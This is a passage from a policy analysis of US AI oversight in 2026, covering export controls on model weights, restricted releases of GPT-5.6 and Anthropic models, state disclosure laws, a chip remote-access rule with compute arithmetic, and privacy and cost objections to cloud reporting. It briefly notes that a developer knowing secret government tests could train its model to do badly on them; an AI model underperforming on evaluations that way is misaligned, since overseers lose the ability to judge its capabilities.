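The June directive treated the use of a hosted model as an export. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce had added a control on exporting the weights themselves, which covered certain advanced closed models but not open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* summarises this control.

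Companies had 120 days to comply. In May 2025, as that period was ending, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Commerce formally removed the control on 19 November 2026, as part of its new rule on access to chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The removal changed little in practice, because the control had hardly been applied.

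The export control on model weights complemented limits on access while it was in force. A company can screen the customers of its hosted model carefully and still lose control of the model if it sends the weights to a careless partner abroad. Developers have commercial reasons to guard their weights, but this rule no longer requires a licence to export them.

### GPT-5.6 and the question of licensing

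On 25 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the government had never before asked an American company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to around 20 companies the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch.

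Order 14409 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing of AI models. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could lawfully impose such a system only under an existing or new statute. But Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October by the legal journal Lawfare, lists what is unclear about the unpublished framework, including which models it covers and whether developers may share them with foreign governments.

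In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner accepts that no single step created a licensing regime. He argues that the steps together did, because the government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early and tells companies when they may release it. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which makes "voluntary" cooperation hard to refuse. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited release.

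For Anthropic, the licence was a legal requirement while the directive lasted. OpenAI faced only a request, but it knew what had happened to its competitor two weeks earlier. "Licensing in practice" accurately describes those few weeks. It is less certain that the phrase describes the system now, because both cases came before the framework existed and the public cannot see how officials have used it since.

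Several of the critics would keep some version of the power. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) thinks the order has the structure of a workable system but should have been mandatory. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by statute. Conner would let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Their main complaint is that the government acted without rules that anyone could read or appeal to.

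### State laws

Three states have published rules, though these mostly concern disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit serious risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they deploy it. If a critical safety incident follows, they must report it within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

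New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build large frontier models, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation could cost them up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

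A safety framework should guide the developer before release, California's model report is due by the time of release, and incident reports come after something has gone wrong. The audits take place every year, whether or not the developer has released anything. None of these duties requires a developer to get a state's approval before releasing a model.

The laws help cyber-security mainly by warning other companies. A report within 72 hours could help them prepare for a similar attack, but it would come too late for the victim if the intruder needs three hours to take over a cloud system.

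### The four cases

Limits on release are most effective against the intruder, who needs a hosted model. The general version refuses to do much of the intruder's work, and the intruder would have to apply and be approved to use the permissive version. An intruder could avoid applying by stealing an approved organisation's access key, so the host would still have to monitor use.

Whether release controls work against the criminal group depends on the developer of the model it downloads, because restrictions would have to come before the weights are public. The American framework exempts open-weight models, even those made by American companies, and Chinese developers have little reason to adopt restrictions voluntarily. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or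 Qwen", two leading Chinese models.

In 2025 the US government also discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breaches. This might have made American hosts more careful, but it would not have affected a group that had downloaded the weights and ran them itself.

Limits on release do not affect the state laboratory, because it never releases its model. The old control on weights might in principle have applied when the laboratory copied its new model home from American machines. But a laboratory hiding behind a front company would very probably not have sought a licence, and the cloud provider could not have told from the traffic that the file contained a restricted model.

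If the security firm qualifies for tiered access, it can do work that a general model might refuse to help with. Before tiers existed, a developer had to either allow such requests from everyone or refuse them all. A firm that does not qualify is in much the same position as Hugging Face's investigators, who turned to an open-weight model when the hosted ones blocked them.

### Secrecy, delay and defenders without access

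Groups on the left and the right have objected to the secrecy of the federal framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the documents. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government identified 30 relevant records in October, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, including the seven-page framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the large companies that have read the rules gain an advantage over those that have not. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller developers also worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that seem "government-approved".

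The government has good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities the government fears most. These risks do not explain why companies cannot read the definition of a covered model, or why the public cannot know how officials choose trusted partners. Conner points out that, without disclosure, a president could give early access to political allies and deny it to their opponents.

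A 30-day review could also shorten defenders' lead, because defenders outside the government do not have the model during the review. AISI estimates that open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, and the review takes up between a seventh and a quarter of that time. Defenders lose those weeks if Chinese developers progress independently, but they lose less if those developers depend on distilling American models, as US agencies allege, because the review then delays the Chinese developers too.

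OpenAI made a related objection when it restricted GPT-5.6, writing that the process "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders. Anthropic's customers, including those using Fable 5 to secure their software, lost access to it without notice.

Defenders of staged release can reply that it gives the strongest models to the people who can do the most with them. When the selected users of Mythos Preview found flaws in critical software, the repairs also protected organisations that installed them but had never had access to the model. Order 14409 also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". A small hospital may still have no staff who can use such a model, so its security will depend on others finding the flaws and on how quickly it installs the repairs.

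## Jurisdiction, privacy and cost

The two presidential orders behind the 2024 proposal gave the Commerce Department authority only over American cloud providers, so the training reports would have left out foreign providers and even the foreign subsidiaries of American ones. A duty to report deployments under the same orders would have had the same gap.

### Moving to another provider

Feldgoise and Dohmen warned that requiring training reports only in the United States would push developers towards foreign providers. An honest company might not want a foreign government to know about its unreleased model, and an attacker would want to avoid notice. American providers would lose business, and Commerce would no longer learn about the training runs. They also expected the reports to alienate allied governments, which would worry about their own developers' privacy and intellectual property.

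They conceded that attackers could escape the identity checks in the same way, but still advised the bureau to go ahead with the checks. One reason to treat identity checks differently from monitoring of training is that attackers who move abroad lose the advantage of American servers, whose traffic looks domestic to American victims. A customer training a model gets no such benefit and can use any data centre with enough suitable chips.

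That condition matters for the largest runs, because few companies anywhere can rent out the 100,000 chips in the earlier example of a run at the American threshold. A smaller run, such as fine-tuning a downloaded model, could move much more easily.

To limit such moves, Feldgoise and Dohmen wanted allies to adopt similar rules first. BSA (2024), a trade association whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, suggested organising this by having developers report their computing to their home governments, which would share the information with one another. Such coordination would close off the most obvious alternatives to American providers, but a government that earns money from hosting foreign customers has little reason to join. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, expects Southeast Asian countries in particular to object to American demands for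 customer checks in their data centres.

The requirement to report training never took effect, so nobody knows how many customers would have left because of it. Chinese companies' behaviour gives some indication. They can legally rent advanced chips in the United States, but Tan finds that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. He thinks the most likely reason is that the US government can collect intelligence more easily within its own borders. Companies can also turn to providers in allied countries, as Tencent has done in a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips.

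The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, estimates that American data centres supply about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips (cited in Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). This is consistent with Tan's explanation, though price and available capacity could also have influenced where Chinese companies rented.

Monitoring deployment can also drive customers away. The criminal group needs only about 24 chips for a few days to run Kimi K3, so it could choose from a great many providers worldwide. An American rule requiring cloud providers to identify such deployments would be much easier to escape than a rule on very large training runs.

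The American hosts of the leading models are in a stronger position because the alternatives are several months behind. A customer who wants the most capable model has to accept their terms, so they can inspect requests without losing every customer who objects. They would lose more if open-weight models caught up, and the first to leave might include security firms with confidential work.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

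Commerce can also reach data centres abroad, because most of their operators want American chips and the department can attach conditions to chip exports. It did this in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, four days after the Bureau of Industry and Security announced it.

The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the seller knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. According to Morrison Foerster, computing is significant above 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked to work as one.

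A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. One that was already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The bureau will decide applications case by case. It is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic:

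total processing performance = top speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, this gives roughly 1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units. A more exact figure comes from Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The law firm equates an earlier quota of 790,000,000 units with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 units each. The new limit is therefore equivalent to:

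12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 40 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. To reach the threshold in Order 14110 they would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about ten and a half years

With 8-bit arithmetic, the time would fall to just over five years. Reaching even the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take more than a year in 16-bit arithmetic. A customer who stayed below the new limit could hardly train a leading model from scratch, but could fine-tune or run one.

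The cluster would also be more than large enough for attacks. At a tenth of their rated speed, its chips could do enough computing in a day for about 300 full attempts by Kimi K3 at AISI's simulated corporate network. The criminal group's 24 chips would be about 3 per cent of the limit.

The rule counts the capacity available to a customer and applies equally to training and inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it wants to deny access to computing on a scale that "can be used for training or running" advanced models. It makes one exception based on use, for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop shows its customers. A data centre relying on this exception would have to find out what its customer was doing or take the customer's word for it.

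Cyber-security is only part of the rule's purpose. The bureau says the main aim is to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls by renting machines in third countries. The activities it fears include cyber-espionage and "targeted cyber-disruption", along with weapons development, the theft of algorithms and disinformation.

This approach avoids CSET's question about whether to monitor training or deployment. A licensing officer does not have to predict what a model will do if the customer cannot get the machines for either purpose. The drawback of this simplicity is that the rule applies equally to a Chinese hospital and a Chinese military laboratory until somebody applies for a licence. It also has no effect on an attacker based in a country not on the list.

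The state laboratory could be subject to the rule if it rented a large cluster abroad. It would then have to hide its ownership from the data centre, which must investigate who owns and controls its customers. Tan lists ways to defeat such checks, including anonymous shell companies, internet connections that hide a user's location, and splitting a training run across clusters. The same methods would have worked against the 2024 proposal.

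According to Tan, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. He considers that enough to fine-tune a leading model but far too few to train a new one. Blackwell chips are faster than the H100, but even at the H100's 15,800 units each, they would total 36 million units, three times the limit. The rule therefore applies to customers much smaller than those the training thresholds were meant to catch.

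### The route through American data centres

The 2024 proposal would have applied only to American providers. The 2026 rule restricts overseas data centres but not those in the United States. Tan explains that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent, so the bureau has few ways to restrict who uses the chips remotely.

ByteDance appears to account for most of China's use of American data centres. Rogelberg reports an estimate that the company will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 Blackwell chips from American providers by the end of 2026, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. Some of these chips may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still owns a minority share.

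Six months before the rule appeared, Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent computing power in the United States. This would reverse the movement that CSET feared. American agencies can observe customers most easily there, but no rule would require cloud providers to tell Commerce what those customers were training or running.

The Remote Access Security Act is meant to give Commerce power over both routes. According to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), it would prohibit foreign entities from using controlled technology through a cloud service or similar system without an export licence. Tan adds that the details would depend on regulations the bureau would write. An earlier version passed the House of Representatives in 2024 and stalled in the Senate.

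The House passed the current bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs, as The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* records. PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still lists it with that committee. Unless the Senate acts, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Some people in government may prefer to keep access open. Tan points out that American law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, so Chinese customers may give them a view of China's progress in AI. He says the value of that intelligence is an open question. Nvidia, which earns money from the chips, also defends remote access. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December that it was a "feature" of the previous policy and not a loophole,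 according to Rogelberg.

### What the law lets a provider disclose

A report that a large job took place reveals much less than the job's contents. It can still conflict with American privacy law. The Stored Communications Act limits what communications and computing companies may tell the government about their customers. BSA describes three levels of protection:

- The government needs a subpoena for basic details such as a customer's name, address and means of payment.
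- It needs a court order for other records about the customer that do not reveal the content of communications.
- It needs a warrant for the content itself.

A training report would have combined basic details with other records. BSA argued that providers could not lawfully send these to Commerce without a subpoena or court order, and that some of the facts might count as content. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), whose nearly 400 members include cloud providers, made the same objection and added that neither a presidential order nor a regulation can override a statute.

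Commerce might have replied that the emergency powers act, which is also a statute, gave it authority to demand the reports. It never finished the rule, so no court has had to decide the question. The objection is still serious because the proposal did not explain how the reports would fit with the Stored Communications Act.

SIIA also argued that recording foreign customers' IP addresses without a court order would be illegal surveillance. This argument looks weaker, because Heim and colleagues found that providers already collect IP addresses for their own purposes.

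BSA suggested that Commerce could avoid much of the conflict by having foreign customers report their own large training runs. The report would cover only the amount of computing, and the provider would only check that the customer had sent it. Honest developers could comply without letting the provider examine their work. The state laboratory could lie about who it was, but the provider could at least compare the amount of computing the laboratory declared with the amount on its bill.

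Identity checks are less of a problem under the Act, because the provider keeps most of the information until investigators obtain legal authority to see it. BSA still objected to keeping records for two years, saying that a large store of personal data attracts thieves, and proposed a limit of 90 days. That limit would protect customers' privacy but make the records much less useful for attribution, since victims may take months to discover a break-in.

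The training reports pose a similar risk. A thief who obtained a collection of them could learn how customers protected their weights and which companies to target.

### Inspecting requests

Inspecting individual requests is far more intrusive than requiring a training report. Users may send a hosted model private source code, medical questions or a map of a client's network, and a host looking for attackers has to examine ordinary users' requests too. A training report would concern only a limited number of developers, at least if the compute threshold is high.

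The comparison also depends on who receives the information. Most of what hosts inspect never reaches the government, whereas the proposed training reports would have gone directly to the Commerce Department, even when nobody suspected the company of wrongdoing.

If the Stored Communications Act applies to hosts of AI models as it does to other computing services, officials would generally need a warrant to see the requests. A host could volunteer them in some circumstances. BSA's list of exceptions includes the customer's consent, an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, and protection of the provider's own rights or property. A provider may also give the police content that appears to concern a crime, but only if it obtained the content inadvertently. A host that had deliberately searched for hackers would probably struggle to meet that condition.

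A government could therefore let hosts run their own checks and pass on evidence of particular attacks, which would intrude on privacy much less than collecting everyone's requests. Two members of Congress introduced a bill along these lines for cloud providers in June 2026. The Cloud Security Act would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Josh Gottheimer, one of the sponsors, said it would give companies "legal clarity", which suggests that legal uncertainty now discourages them from reporting.

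According to BSA, contracts and some local laws restrict cloud providers from examining their customers' work, and the bill would not give them a better view of it. Telemetry would intrude less, but it cannot distinguish attackers from other customers who run language models.

Foreign customers have particular reason to worry, because American agencies may already be able to collect their data from American providers. SIIA warned that new reporting duties could endanger the agreement under which companies transfer personal data from the European Union to the United States. The European Court of Justice struck down the previous agreement in July 2020, after finding that American law did not adequately protect Europeans' data. Training reports contain little personal data, so they alone seem to pose only a modest threat to the current agreement. Compulsory disclosure of Europeans' requests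 to a hosted model would give much stronger grounds for a legal challenge.

### What the rules would cost

The largest cost estimate in the comments concerns identity checks. SIIA started from a figure of $25 billion for what American banks spent on such checks in 2019, about 5.2 per cent of their revenue. It applied the same share to the American cloud industry:

$48.6 billion × 5.2 per cent ≈ $2.5 billion a year

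SIIA said the $2.5 billion figure was significantly higher than the bureau's own estimate. But the calculation assumes that cloud providers would spend the same share of their revenue as banks. In the same comment, SIIA argues that opening a bank account is "vastly different" from opening a cloud account and warns against easy comparisons between the industries. The figure is better treated as a warning that the cost could be large than as a forecast. It is also not an estimate of the cost of training reports.

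BSA gave a more concrete reason to expect high costs. A provider cannot know which customers are foreign until it has checked all of them, so a rule about foreign customers would require checking American accounts too. Staff would have to examine documents in many languages and trace the owners of companies. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubted that this work would reduce abuse at all.

The industry was open to some forms of customer identification. BSA thought such requirements could play "an important role" in overseeing AI if they focused on the most capable models. Microsoft, a BSA member, had proposed an early version of the idea, as Egan and Heim acknowledged. Commerce still uses identity checks in its chip controls. One set of licence conditions in the Federal Register requires buyers of certain chips in China to screen remote users and block unauthorised ones.

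The table separates the two associations' main objections by the part of the proposal they concern.

| Objection | Who made it | Part of the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Providers would have to check every customer to find the foreign ones | BSA | Identity checks |
| Attackers would use false identities or middlemen | SIIA | Identity checks |
| Providers would keep personal records for too long | BSA | Identity checks |
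| The definition of a reportable model is too vague | BSA and SIIA | Training reports |
| Providers do not know their customers' training or security practices | BSA and SIIA | Training reports |
| Disclosure without legal process would break the Stored Communications Act | BSA and SIIA | Training reports |
| Customers would move to foreign providers | BSA and SIIA | Both |

The cost of training reports would have depended mainly on how many customers they covered. SIIA thought the words "could result" in the definition of a covered transaction would force providers to question almost everyone who bought computing, because almost any purchase might contribute to a large model. The penalties would have encouraged such caution, since a violation could bring a civil fine of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and a criminal violation could bring up to 20 years in prison.

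Commerce could have removed most of this burden by setting a high compute threshold. BSA recommended 10²⁶ operations, and at that threshold a provider might have had to question only a handful of customers. SIIA also wanted the bureau to exclude fine-tuning. Both changes would have made the reports cheaper but less useful, since they would have exempted an attacker who fine-tuned a downloaded model.

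Providers would still have faced some costs. SIIA expected that they would have to renegotiate contracts to obtain information that customers regard as trade secrets. If a customer refused, the provider would have had to lose the business or break the rule. This objection applies especially to training reports, because a description of how a company trains its models is much more sensitive than a name and a payment method.

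Monitoring deployment divides the cost differently. Large hosts already pay for classifiers and investigators, so a duty to use them might add little to their bills, but a small company serving an open-weight model may have no investigators. A cloud provider required to identify every deployment of a capable model would have to examine many more customers than one that reported only the largest training runs.

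The comments gave little attention to monitoring by hosts. BSA asked Commerce to state that the proposal excluded online software services, in which the provider supplies and controls the program. It argued that attackers using such predefined software posed little risk. Commercial hosted models generally work this way, and the intrusions Anthropic has since reported show that they pose a considerable risk.

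Both associations, however, preferred anti-abuse programmes to compulsory identity checks. SIIA wanted Commerce to develop best practices with the industry and require providers to adopt them. Companies have an interest in rules based on what they already do. But such programmes look for signs of an attack in progress, so they are closer to CSET's idea of monitoring use than anything in the training reports is.
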